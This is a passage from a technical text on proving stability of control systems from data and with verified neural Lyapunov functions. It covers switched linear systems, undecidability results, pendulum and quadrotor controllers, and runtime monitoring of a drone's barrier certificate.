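The proof for the heating plant used the plant's equations. Engineers often know only the form of a system's equations, and a few measurements can then supply the missing numbers. When the form is known, even three recorded states can be enough to prove convergence.

### Three states of a linear system

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and each step multiplies it by the same unknown 2×2 matrix A, so x(t+1) = Ax(t). An error-free sensor records three states:

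(1, 0), (0.5, 0.2), (0.45, 0.16)

Multiplying A by (1, 0) gives the first column of A, so that column is (0.5, 0.2). The third state is A times the second state, which equals 0.5 times the first column plus 0.2 times the second column. Solving for the second column gives (1, 0.3), so the rows of A are (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.3).

The *eigenvalues* of A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks states in certain directions. Here they solve λ² − 0.8λ − 0.05 = 0, so they are about 0.86 and −0.06. A linear system of this kind is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. The three states are therefore enough to prove that every run of the system converges to zero, including unrecorded runs.

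This works because the first two states do not lie on one line through the origin. In n dimensions, n + 1 states determine A if the first n are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. If the first n are dependent, the records may not determine whether the system is stable. Suppose the sensor records (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0.81, 0). The first column of A is then (0.9, 0), but the second could be (0, 0.5), which makes the system stable, or (0, 2), which makes it unstable.

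Even so, this run certainly converges, because each step multiplies it by 0.9. For a linear law without noise in n dimensions, the first n + 1 exact states determine the rest of a run, because at least one of them is a linear combination of the earlier ones, and the same combination, shifted in time, holds at every later step. These states are therefore enough to decide whether the run converges, but deciding whether the system is stable also requires data that cover all directions.

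By the same reasoning, four exact readings are enough to detect the hidden growing part of the error in the section on adaptive control. The error obeys x(t+2) = 1.91x(t+1) − 0.909x(t), and the readings determine both coefficients. But the calculation divides by x(0)x(2) − x(1)², which is only about 0.000000000012, so the readings would need to be correct to more than eleven decimal places.

### Measurement error near an eigenvalue of 1

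In the first example, if each of the six recorded numbers is off by at most 0.01, every matrix that fits the records still has both eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value, so the system must be stable.

Now suppose the system again starts at (1, 0) and moves to (0.5, 0.2), but its third state is either (0.598, 0.16) or (0.602, 0.16). The largest eigenvalue is about 0.998 in the first case and 1.002 in the second, so only the first system is stable. A sensor that rounds to two decimals reads (0.60, 0.16) in both cases.

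A longer run separates these two systems. After the first few steps, each step multiplies the state by almost exactly the largest eigenvalue. Over the next 300 steps, the state shrinks to about 0.6 of its size in the stable system and grows to about 1.6 times its size in the unstable one. The closer the eigenvalue is to 1, the longer the run must be. If it is exactly 1, systems with slightly smaller and slightly larger eigenvalues also fit any finite record that contains errors.

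### Switching between unknown modes

The assumption of a single matrix is often too strong. A *switched linear system* has several matrices, called modes, and may use a different one at each step. It can be unstable even when every mode is stable. Suppose one mode turns (a, b) into (2b, 0), and another turns it into (0, 2a). Either mode alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the modes alternate, the state can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), doubling at every step.

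The *joint spectral radius* ρ measures the fastest long-run growth per step that any switching sequence can produce:

ρ = lim (k → ∞) of the maximum of ‖A₁A₂…Aₖ‖^(1/k)

Here each of A₁ to Aₖ can be any of the modes, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For the alternating example, ρ is 2. All runs converge to zero under every switching sequence exactly when ρ is below 1.

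Testing only periodic switching sequences is not enough to establish that a system is stable under every sequence. In *Switched systems that are periodically stable may be unstable*, Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov prove that there are two 2×2 matrices for which every periodic product converges to zero but some non-periodic product does not.

Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, bound ρ from recorded steps alone. The observer knows the dimension n and the number of modes m, or an upper limit on it, but sees neither the matrices nor which mode is active. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

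1. Draw N starting states at random from the unit sphere. From each state x, let the system take one step in a randomly chosen mode, and record the next state y. The sphere is enough because doubling x doubles y.
2. Find a quadratic function V, positive away from zero, and the smallest number γ for which V(y) ≤ γ²V(x) in every recorded pair. The square root of V serves as a measure of length, and γ is the worst recorded growth in that length.
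3. Bound the share of all combinations of state and mode, recorded or not, that break this inequality. V has only n(n+1)/2 coefficients to adjust, so if it fits many random pairs, it probably fits most others.
4. Turn this share into an upper bound on ρ.

### From most directions to all directions

The fourth step is needed because a function that decreases in almost every direction can belong to an unstable system. Kenanian and colleagues give the example of a matrix that shrinks one coordinate and stretches the other. One such matrix turns (a, b) into (0.14a, 1.01b). The ordinary length of the state falls in about 91% of directions, but every run with b ≠ 0 eventually grows without limit.

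If the state shrinks by a large enough margin in the measured directions, the system must be stable even though some directions were not measured. Suppose a system in the plane shrinks the state to at most 0.95 of its length in 90% of directions, whichever mode is active. In the worst case, the other 10% form two opposite arcs of 18° each. Take the unit vectors at the two ends of one arc. Their average points to the middle of the arc and has length cos 9°, or about 0.988. Each mode is linear, so it sends this average to the average of the two images, whose length is at most 0.95. It therefore sends a unit vector in the same direction to one of length at most 0.95/0.988, or about 0.962. The bound is no larger in any other direction, so ρ is at most 0.962 and the system is stable.

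In the unstable example, the length falls in 91% of directions, but it barely falls near the edge of the bad arcs. The same argument with 1 in place of 0.95 gives a bound of 1.010, which does not prove stability.

The guarantee for unsampled states therefore depends on linearity, and it weakens as the dimension grows. Kenanian and colleagues tested a system with four dimensions and six modes at 95% confidence. With 5,820 recorded steps, their formula leaves up to 0.3% of the combinations of state and mode unaccounted for. These may all lie in different directions, so with six modes, up to 1.7% of directions may be affected. That share would raise the bound by less than 0.1% in two dimensions, but it raises the bound by at least 6% in four.

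The true ρ of this system was about 0.918. The upper bound fell below 1 only at 5,820 steps, the largest number tried. In another example, a controller shares a wireless channel with other users, and the mode depends on who gets which time slot. About 500 samples were enough to bring the bound below 1, again at 95% confidence.

The 95% means that if someone repeated the experiment many times with new random samples, the computed bound would be at or above the true ρ at least 95% of the time. The bound was correct in 9,921 of 10,000 randomly generated test cases, so the method is more cautious than it has to be.

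The same data also give a lower bound, ρ ≥ γ/√n, that holds with certainty. If γ is above √n, the system is therefore unstable, meaning that some switching sequence prevents convergence.

### Conditions on the switching guarantee

The upper bound depends on how the system switches between modes. Kenanian and colleagues assume that all modes are equally likely, or at least that the observer knows a positive lower limit on the probability of each. Without such a limit, a dangerous mode could be so rare that it never appears in the records.

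The original proof also had a gap. In *Comments on "Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems"*, Berger and Wang point out that it applied a theorem about convex optimisation problems to a problem that is not convex. They show that the conclusion still holds if no mode is a diagonalisable matrix whose eigenvalues all have the same absolute value. This condition excludes pure rotations, for example, but they expect it to hold in most practical cases.

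Some stable switched systems have no quadratic function that decreases in every mode, so more one-step samples would not help certify them. Kenanian and colleagues therefore also allow records of several consecutive steps, but with m modes there are mˡ possible sequences of l steps, and covering these sequences takes many more samples. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) instead replaces the quadratic function with higher-degree polynomials.

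The bound also gets worse if V measures length very differently in different directions. In *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme*, Vuille, Berger and Jungers attribute this to sampling the states uniformly, and look for a better distribution.

### Nonlinear systems with smooth motion

When a system isn't linear, its behaviour in sampled directions no longer limits its behaviour in the directions between them, so extending a guarantee to unsampled states requires another assumption. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) use smoothness in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*. They record n trajectories from random starting states and search for a Lyapunov function V, such as a neural network, that decreases along all of them at a required rate, with some margin.

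The first result bounds the share of new trajectories, drawn in the same way, on which V fails to decrease as required. With high probability over the sample, this share is at most of order k/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of adjustable parameters in V. The result assumes that all trajectories stay in a bounded region.

The second result concerns individual states. Suppose the bad starting states, those whose trajectories violate the condition, fill at most a share ε of the starting region's volume. Any ball inside the region that takes up a larger share must then contain a good state, so every starting state that is not too close to the edge has a good one nearby. If the region is a ball of radius 1 and ε is 1%, the nearest good state for such a state can be up to about 0.1 away in two dimensions and 0.46 away in six.

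Two assumptions carry the guarantee from the good state to its neighbour:

- *Incremental stability*: a known bound limits how far apart two trajectories can be at any later time, given how far apart they started. The bound shrinks to zero with the starting distance.
- *Gradient bounds*: V and its rate of change along trajectories vary only gradually from one state to the next.

The neighbour's trajectory then stays close to the good one, and V falls at nearly the same rate along both. This argument fails near the equilibrium, because the required rate of decrease goes to zero there but the comparison error does not. The theorem therefore excludes a small ball around the equilibrium. Halving the ball's radius takes about 16 times as many trajectories in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six. Boffi and colleagues say that this exponential growth is unavoidable without more structure.

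Incremental stability is a strong assumption in a stability proof because it already implies Lyapunov stability. If one of the two trajectories stays at the equilibrium, the other remains close to it if it starts close enough. The data add a rate at which trajectories approach the equilibrium, down to the excluded ball. An engineer who doubts that the system is stable would have to justify the assumption in some other way.

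In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot received a random push and a hand-tuned controller returned it to standing. Boffi and colleagues trained V on 50,000 such recoveries and tested it on 10,000 others. In the median trial, they found with 99% confidence that at most 1.11% of recoveries include a point where V fails to decrease. Each test covered 199 steps, so the bound does not cover later steps. It also does not measure how often the robot falls, since V can rise briefly during a successful recovery.

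### Nonlinear systems with known terms

Much smaller samples are enough if engineers know which terms can appear in the equations but not their coefficients. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) makes this assumption. For an inverted pendulum, the terms are the angle, the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the motor torque. The rates of change of the angle and angular velocity are then an unknown matrix A times this list of terms.

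Finding A is the same kind of problem as in the linear example, with the list of terms in place of the state. Each sample records the state, the torque and the rates of change. Exact samples determine A if their lists of terms span all four dimensions, and four samples can be enough. The list may include terms whose coefficients are zero, but if it leaves out a term that matters, such as an unexpected kind of friction, the guarantee no longer applies to the real pendulum.

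For the pendulum, Hu and colleagues used 50 samples, with an error of up to 0.01 in each recorded rate of change. Many matrices fit such data, so they trained a neural network controller and a neural Lyapunov function together and required the function to decrease for all of these matrices. A solver then proved that the condition holds at every state in a bounded region except a small ball around the upright position. The next section explains this kind of proof. The result covers every pendulum consistent with the data, and it relies on a known error bound where the sampling methods use a confidence level.

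Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues approximate the motion by a linear system and bound the difference using the curvature of the equations. They estimate the maximum curvature from its values at many sampled points in the ball. A higher value between those points could invalidate the bound, so this step is not fully proved unless someone bounds the curvature over the whole ball.

More data can make the proof harder, because the method's bound on the combined measurement error grows with the number of samples. The method still produced proofs with up to 1,000 samples. The difficulty comes from how it combines the errors. If the error in each sample has a known limit, an extra sample can only rule out candidate matrices.

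### When complete equations are not enough

So far, the obstacle has been missing information about the system. For some classes of systems, however, no general procedure can decide stability even from the exact equations. A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case after finitely many steps. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, prove two such results about pairs of matrices with rational entries:

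- No algorithm decides, for every such pair, whether the set of all products of the two matrices is bounded.
- No algorithm decides, for every such pair, whether ρ ≤ 1.

A switched linear system is Lyapunov stable under arbitrary switching exactly when the set of all products of its matrices is bounded. If no product lengthens a vector by more than a factor M, then any state that starts within δ = ε/M of the origin stays within ε of it. If there is no such M, some products carry states from arbitrarily close to the origin to a distance greater than ε, however large ε is.

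Such proofs use a *reduction*, which shows that an algorithm for one problem would also solve another that is known to be undecidable. One suitable undecidable problem concerns a machine with finitely many states that reads words letter by letter and moves between states at random, with a separate matrix of transition probabilities for each letter. No algorithm decides, for every such machine and every threshold c, whether some word leads to an accepting state with probability above c.

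To turn this into a question about products, add one more matrix, R, to the letter matrices. R = (1/c)·f·s, where s is the row of starting probabilities and f is the column with 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. If W is the product of the letter matrices for some word, then s·W·f is the probability p that the machine accepts the word, and therefore

R·W·R = (p/c)·R

Each word between two copies of R thus multiplies the product by p/c. If some word has p above c, repeating it makes the products grow exponentially, so they are unbounded and ρ is above 1. If no word has p above c, these factors never exceed 1. Products of the letter matrices are also bounded, because their entries are probabilities, so all products are bounded and ρ is at most 1. An algorithm for either matrix problem would therefore decide the question about the machine, which no algorithm can do.

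The construction uses several matrices, but two larger ones can replace them. The first has the original matrices as blocks along its diagonal, and the second shifts the blocks cyclically. Shifting the right number of times between multiplications produces any product of the original matrices as a block.

A program can at least confirm stability in the stricter sense, ρ < 1. If ρ is below 1, then for some k all products of k matrices shrink every vector, and a program that tries k = 1, 2, 3, ... will eventually find such a k. If ρ is above 1, some finite product has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, and a program can find that too. Neither search ends for the pair that Blondel, Theys and Vladimirov showed to exist, because its ρ is exactly 1. The theorem about ρ ≤ 1 does not by itself settle whether another algorithm could decide ρ < 1. *The spectral radius of a pair of matrices is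 hard to compute* (Tsitsiklis and Blondel, 1996) shows that deciding whether all products of two given matrices are stable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm decides this efficiently in all cases.

Bell, Halava and Hirvensalo (2010) report in *On the Joint Spectral Radius for Bounded Matrix Languages* that convergence from every starting state becomes decidable when the number of switches is limited, but boundedness remains undecidable. Convergence becomes easy to decide because the system must eventually stay in one mode forever. If any mode can be that last one, checking the eigenvalues of each mode separately is enough.

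Stability can be undecidable even without a free choice of modes. In *The Stability of Saturated Linear Dynamical Systems Is Undecidable* (2001), Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis consider systems that multiply the state by a fixed rational matrix and then clip each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. They show that no algorithm can decide, for every such matrix, whether the system is globally asymptotically stable. Clipping lets the system imitate the "if" steps of a computer program, so the question of whether a program halts can be turned into a question about whether states converge.

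A neural network that clips its outputs and feeds them back into itself has the same form, so no tool can decide stability for all such networks. It may still be possible to prove that a particular network is stable, for example with a Lyapunov function that passes its checks.

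## A neural network that balances a pendulum, with a verified Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, like the height of a marble at each position in a bowl. If V has sides that rise all the way round, as a bowl does, and its value falls from every state except the target, then every trajectory must approach the target. For some other shapes of V, the value can fall in the same way without every trajectory approaching the target.

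Suppose the state x follows x' = f(x), where f is smooth and the equilibrium is at 0. Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate V'(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x), where the gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each coordinate. This rate depends only on the current state.

Let V be smooth on an open region D, and let Ω be a *level set*, the set of all states in D with V(x) ≤ c for some c > 0. Lyapunov's theorem for a bounded region has three conditions:

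- Ω is closed and bounded.
- V is 0 at the equilibrium and positive at every other state in Ω.
- V' is negative at every state in Ω except the equilibrium.

The equilibrium is then asymptotically stable, and every trajectory that starts in Ω stays there and converges to it. The proof has four steps:

1. *The trajectory stays in Ω.* V is falling wherever it equals c, so V − c works as a barrier function. Because Ω is bounded, the trajectory also cannot run off to infinity.
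2. *A small V means a small distance.* Take any ε > 0. The states in Ω at distance ε or more from the equilibrium form a closed and bounded set on which V is positive, so V has a smallest value m > 0 there. Any state in Ω with V < m is therefore within ε of the equilibrium.
3. *The equilibrium is stable.* V is continuous and starts from 0 at the equilibrium, so there is a δ such that all states within δ lie in Ω and have V < m. V never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts within δ stays within ε.
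4. *The trajectory converges.* Suppose V stayed above some level L > 0 forever. The states in Ω with V ≥ L form a closed and bounded set without the equilibrium, so V' has a largest value −γ there, with γ > 0. V would then fall by at least γ per unit of time and drop below L within c/γ time units, which is a contradiction. So V eventually falls below every m from step 2, and the trajectory ends up within every ε.

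Step 4 turns the claim about infinite time into a condition on single states. V falls at a rate of at least γ at every state in the set, and γ exists because the set is closed and bounded. Without this common rate, V could fall at every state but ever more slowly, and level off above 0.

### The region of attraction

Take x' = −x + x³ with V = x². Then V' = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. The theorem applies to every set V ≤ c with c < 1, so every trajectory that starts strictly between −1 and 1 converges to 0. A trajectory that starts at 1 or −1 stays there. When |x| > 1, the cubic term is larger than the linear term, so x moves away from 0. The quantity (x² − 1)/x² grows as e^(2t), and x becomes infinite when this quantity reaches 1. If x starts at 1.1, this happens when e^(2t) = 1.21/0.21, which is after about 0.88 time units.

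The *region of attraction* of an equilibrium is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it. Here it is the interval from −1 to 1, excluding the endpoints. Short runs don't reliably show where it ends. After one time unit, the trajectory that started at 0.999 has only reached 0.993, and the one that started at 1.001 has only reached 1.007.

The same system shows what goes wrong with an unbounded level set. Replace V by

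V = x²/(1 + x⁴)

This function is also 0 at 0 and positive elsewhere. Its rate of change is negative at every state except 0, 1 and −1. The level set V ≤ 0.4 contains neither 1 nor −1, so the second and third conditions hold throughout it. But the set has an unbounded piece, |x| ≥ 1.41, as well as a bounded one, |x| ≤ 0.71. A trajectory from 1.5 starts in the unbounded piece and reaches infinity in 0.29 time units, while V falls steadily to 0. Step 2 of the proof fails because V has no positive minimum far from the equilibrium. Restricting D to |x| < 1 leaves only the bounded piece, for which the theorem is true.

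### A pendulum with a weak motor

A pendulum stands upright on a motor. Its state is the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. The unit of torque is the torque gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. Without friction, and with a suitable unit of time (about a third of a second for a one-metre pendulum), the equations of motion are θ' = ω and ω' = sin θ + u, where u is the motor torque.

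The rule u = −sin θ − θ − ω cancels gravity and acts as a spring and a damper, so ω' = −θ − ω. A natural first candidate is V = θ² + ω². Its rate of change is −2ω², which is 0 whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, so the state (0.3, 0) is a counterexample to the condition that V strictly decreases away from the upright equilibrium. Adding the term θω fixes this, because the rate of change of V = θ² + θω + ω² is exactly −V.

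A real motor has limited torque. In a common benchmark the limit is 1.02, barely enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. The rule never calls for a torque above 2√V, so the proof holds in the level set V ≤ 0.26, which reaches angles of about 34 degrees. Outside this set the motor may be at its limit and V can rise, as it does at θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.6, where V is 0.91. Yet from this state the pendulum swings out to about 1.04 radians, stops and returns upright. The region of attraction is therefore larger than the level set that can be verified with this V. Neural networks are used to search for a better V and a better controller.

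### Training a controller together with its certificate

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using counterexamples from a logic solver. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues found counterexamples with a gradient-based search, which takes less computation, and did the rigorous check only after training. They also treated controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the full state.

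*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes a pendulum among its test systems. One network computes the torque, and its last layer keeps the torque within the motor's limit and makes it exactly 0 at the upright position. Another network computes V, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The first stage of training aims at a particular V, based on an idea of Zubov's, that equals 1 on the edge of the region of attraction. Its value at each starting state is found by integrating some power of the distance from the equilibrium over the whole future, then taking the tanh of the total. A trajectory that settles quickly enough has a finite total and so a value below 1, while one that never settles gets the value 1. For x' = −x + x³, with the squared distance, V = x²/(2 − x²), which equals 1 exactly at x = ±1.

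Because simulating every trajectory to its end would take too long, Li and colleagues simulate only a fraction of a second and use the network's value at the last state in place of the rest of the trajectory. They draw training states from both sides of the current estimate of the region's edge. They also occasionally enlarge the training box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories reach. For the pendulum with the weak motor, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second to ±27.6 radians and ±69.6 radians per second.

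The second stage corrects both networks by training them on counterexamples, as with the docking certificate, but it finds the counterexamples with a gradient search instead of Marabou. The two stages together took about 23 minutes for the weak motor.

Li and colleagues also stopped training after the first stage on a task where a cart balances a pole. All the resulting controllers passed a test on randomly sampled trajectories, but none of their certificates passed the formal check. A controller can therefore do well on sampled trajectories without a valid certificate, and the second stage is needed to get one.

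### Checking every state in a box

A gradient search that finds no counterexample may have missed one. To rule this out, a verifier computes an upper bound on V' over a whole box of states. If the bound is negative, V' is negative at every state in the box.

For x' = −x + x³ and V = x², the calculation fits on paper. V' is the sum of −2x² and 2x⁴. On the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term is at most −0.5 and the second at most 1.31, so V' is at most 0.81. This proves nothing, although the true maximum is −0.31. The bound is too high because it combines the worst case of one term at x = 0.5 with the worst case of the other at x = 0.9. Splitting the interval reduces the error:

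| Interval | Upper bound on V' | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.81 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.02 | proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.33 | split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.16 | proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.03 | split |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | −0.24 | proved |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | −0.13 | proved |

Four small intervals cover the large one, so V' is negative at all of the infinitely many states in the large interval. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

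The verifier α,β-CROWN applies it to neural networks, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The verifier bounds each operation above and below with straight lines instead of constants. For example, if z lies between −1 and 2, the function max(z, 0), a common building block of networks, is never above the line (2/3)(z + 1) and never below the line 0. The verifier combines such lines backward from the output to the state into a single linear bound, whose extreme value is at a corner of the box. Lines also preserve some of the connection between terms. For z between 0 and 1, constant bounds place z − z between −1 and 1, while linear bounds give exactly 0.

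The region to be verified is a level set of V. The verifier checks that at least one of these holds at every state in a surrounding box: V is above c₂, V is below c₁, or V' is negative. Here c₂ is the value of V at the region's outer edge, and c₁ is its value at the edge of a small set around the target that the check leaves out. If the level set touches the side of the box, the motion there must point inward. Otherwise a trajectory could leave through the side while V is still falling and enter unchecked states.

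Older work often used an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of formulas. The solver searches the band for a state with V' ≥ 0 and either returns a candidate counterexample or proves that there is none. For the pendulum with the weak motor, Li and colleagues report that verification took 1,709 seconds with the solver dReal and 3.9 seconds with α,β-CROWN, which processes thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. For the cart with the pole, dReal returned no answer.

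In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) use the verifier during training. They adjust the networks to lower the bound over each box, instead of the value at single counterexamples, and split the boxes whose bound stays positive. For the weak motor, training started with 58,080 boxes and ended with 2.3 million, of which 99.91% needed no further splitting. The final check can start from these boxes.

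### How far the proofs reach

The table gives the volume of each certified region and the time the proof took. Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues use models that advance in discrete steps, while Li and colleagues use continuous time, so comparisons with the last column are rough. The volumes in that column are averages over five training runs.

| System | State dimension | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
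|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 in 33 s | 505 in 1.8 s | 2,947 in 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 in 25 s | 458 in 2.2 s | 1,169 in 3.9 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | – | 1.35 in 2.7 s | 306 in 21 h |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 47 in 16 s | no proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 in 1.1 h | 54 in 49 s | partial proof in 58 h |
| Planar quadrotor, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 0.0000000067 in 8.9 h | 0.0000011 in 0.8 h | – |
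| Full quadrotor | 12 | – | – | no proof |

Comparing regions by volume exaggerates progress in high dimensions. The eight-dimensional region of Shi and colleagues has 164 times the volume of the earlier one, but this is equivalent to stretching it by a factor of only about 1.9 in each direction.

The work of splitting grows quickly. Even starting from the training boxes, the verifier had to examine 12 more boxes for the pendulum with the strong motor, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the version with estimated states.

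The partial proof for the planar quadrotor covers a thin shell around the level set V ≤ 0.2. V falls everywhere in the shell, so a quadrotor that starts inside the level set never leaves it, which is a safety property. The proof does not cover the states deeper inside, so the quadrotor might circle there forever without converging. For the full quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but the gradient search still often found states where V does not fall.

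### The set around the equilibrium

The check leaves out a small set around the target because V' is 0 at the equilibrium, so no verifier can prove that it is negative there. Close to the equilibrium, the margin is smaller than the error in the bounds. In the hand calculation, the bound for the interval from 0 to h is 2h⁴, which is positive however small h is. Splitting the interval doesn't fix this, because one piece always touches 0. A learned V can also have its minimum slightly off the target.

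Li and colleagues prove that if V' is negative in the band between c₁ and c₂, every trajectory that starts in the large level set enters the small one in finite time and never leaves it. This is region stability, as for the heated plant, and does not guarantee convergence to the upright position. For one pendulum with the weak motor, the small set has an area of 0.17, or 0.016% of the certified region. If the set were a disc, its radius would be 0.23, and the proof would still allow the pendulum to end up leaning 13 degrees to one side.

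A guarantee of arrival "in finite time" also sets no deadline. The tutorial's version of the theorem provides one by requiring V' ≤ −κV in the band, for some fixed κ > 0. V then takes at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ to fall from c₂ to c₁. With this pendulum's thresholds, c₂ = 0.98 and c₁ = 0.0103, a κ of 0.1 per second would guarantee arrival within 46 seconds.

In discrete time, a numerical tolerance can have the same effect as an excluded set. In the tutorial's introductory example, the next value of V may exceed 0.9V by up to one millionth, so V can settle at 0.00001 instead of 0.

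A local argument can cover the states near the equilibrium that the verifier excludes. For x' = −x + x³, the cubic term is at most 1% of the linear term when |x| ≤ 0.1, so x² still falls there. If a verifier covers the states from |x| = 0.05 outward, the two proofs overlap and together establish convergence. For a pendulum with a smooth neural controller, the local argument can use a linear approximation, as Hu and colleagues did inside their excluded ball. If the eigenvalues of the linear system have negative real parts, the system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. The local argument covers the excluded set if that set fits inside a sublevel set where this function still falls despite the approximation error.

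This argument also confirms that the target is an equilibrium, which a check that excludes the region around the target cannot do. Li and colleagues tested published controllers from an earlier method and found that none had the right control value at the target. One of them, meant to bring a cart to rest at a mark, applied a force of 0.37 when the cart was already at rest there. This force would push the cart off the mark, so the cart could not converge to it.

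When the plant is linear and only the controller is a neural network, a proof can avoid boxes and excluded sets. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use the fact that a typical network operation φ returns a value between 0 and its input. Consider x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.4φ(x(t)). The next state must lie between 0.5x and 0.9x, so x² falls by at least 19% per step, however close x is to 0. For larger systems, the same reasoning gives a single matrix inequality, and if a solver finds matrices that satisfy it, the system converges exponentially from every starting state. The inequality has to hold for every operation with these bounds, not just the one in the network, so it can fail for a controller that works. Their training procedure accepts a controller only after it passes a separate check.

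### The model and the machine

A valid proof applies to the equations, which the real pendulum may not follow exactly. Suppose a slightly tilted mounting adds a constant torque of 0.1 to the hand-built controller's pendulum. The pendulum then comes to rest 0.1 radians from upright. Any nonzero constant torque would prevent it from converging to upright.

Region stability is more robust. With an extra torque of at most 0.1 in either direction, constant or varying, V still falls wherever it is above 0.04 in the certified region, so the pendulum ends up within about 13 degrees of upright, plus an arbitrarily small margin. If such disturbances are present, convergence to a point can't be guaranteed anyway, so excluding a set of that size gives up little.

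A proof can account for such differences. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies a pendulum controller for a family of plants, including those in which the motor delivers any fixed fraction between 75% and 125% of the commanded torque. The certified area was 6.0 for the initial controller and certificate, 7.1 after training only the certificate, and 8.1 after training both. The guarantee applies only if the real plant belongs to this family.

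### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a Lyapunov function is weak evidence that the system is unstable. The hand-built V failed at a state from which the pendulum returns upright, and a verifier can also run out of time on a valid V. When Shi and colleagues checked networks for the eight-dimensional quadrotor from scratch, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. Starting from the training boxes, it verified the same networks in 0.8 hours.

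Even a genuine counterexample refutes only the candidate V, because another function may work for the same controller. Showing that the system is unstable requires evidence about its motion, such as a second equilibrium in the supposed region of attraction or an eigenvalue with positive real part. Alessandro Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes certificates as sufficient proofs. It is a separate question whether a certificate must exist whenever a property holds, and he calls that question newer and less explored for the probabilistic systems he surveys.

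### Contraction

A *contraction* certificate proves that the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), for some c > 0. It doesn't require knowing the equilibrium in advance, and it can also help a controller follow a moving target.

The contraction condition can be harder to satisfy. For x' = −x + x³, the ordinary distance between neighbouring trajectories shrinks only where |x| < 0.58. States at 0.90 and 0.95 both converge to 0, but they move apart at first because the one at 0.90 moves faster. A contraction certificate may therefore use a measure of distance that varies with the state. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train such a measure together with a controller in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, they obtained both, along with a verified region,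 in under ten minutes of training. Their check needs 1,024 matrix calculations for the whole region, while a direct method would need more than 10³⁰.

A contraction region need not be invariant. If two trajectories leave it, the bound on their distance no longer applies. The tutorial therefore first proves that a level set of a Lyapunov function is invariant, then checks contraction inside it.

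## A delivery drone monitored together with its certificate

Verifying the pendulum's Lyapunov function required the equations of motion, or at least a list of the terms in them. Without these, a verifier cannot bound V' over a box of states, but an engineer can still run the system and check whether the certificate's conditions hold at each state it visits. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) does this for a simulated delivery drone and uses the failures to retrain the controller and the certificate.

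The drone must carry a parcel to its destination through a city where 1,024 other drones fly fixed routes. Its state consists of eight numbers: three for position, three for velocity and two for tilt. The controller is a neural network whose inputs are the drone's own state and the states of the eight nearest drones. The monitor is given the destination and the set of unsafe states, but not the equations of motion. It receives a state every 0.1 seconds for two minutes, or 1,200 states per run.

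The task and the method used to train the first controller come from *SABLAS* (Qin, Sun and Fan, 2022). In that paper, the drone has to avoid collisions and arrive before the test episode ends, so a finite run is enough to check both requirements. Yu and colleagues replace the deadline with a requirement that the distance to the destination go to zero as time goes to infinity. They call this asymptotic stability, but their definition requires only convergence.

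Like the cart's monitor, a monitor that receives only the drone's states can report a collision but never a failure to converge. It also reports a collision only after it happens. Yu and colleagues give these as their two reasons for monitoring the certificate too.

### Checking the barrier function

Yu and colleagues use the opposite sign convention from the docking section, so B must be at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B is at least 0, it must also satisfy B' + B ≥ 0. They call this the non-decreasing condition, although it lets B fall at a rate up to its current value. When B is 4, it can fall at a rate of at most 4 per second, and when B is 0, it cannot fall at all.

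The certificate monitor issues a warning in four cases:

- The state is unsafe.
- The state is a starting state and B is negative.
- B is negative at any other state.
- B is at least 0, but B' + B appears to be negative.

In the third case, the state itself may satisfy every condition, since B is allowed to be negative at safe states. But a valid barrier function never becomes negative on a run from a starting state, so one of the conditions must have failed earlier in the run.

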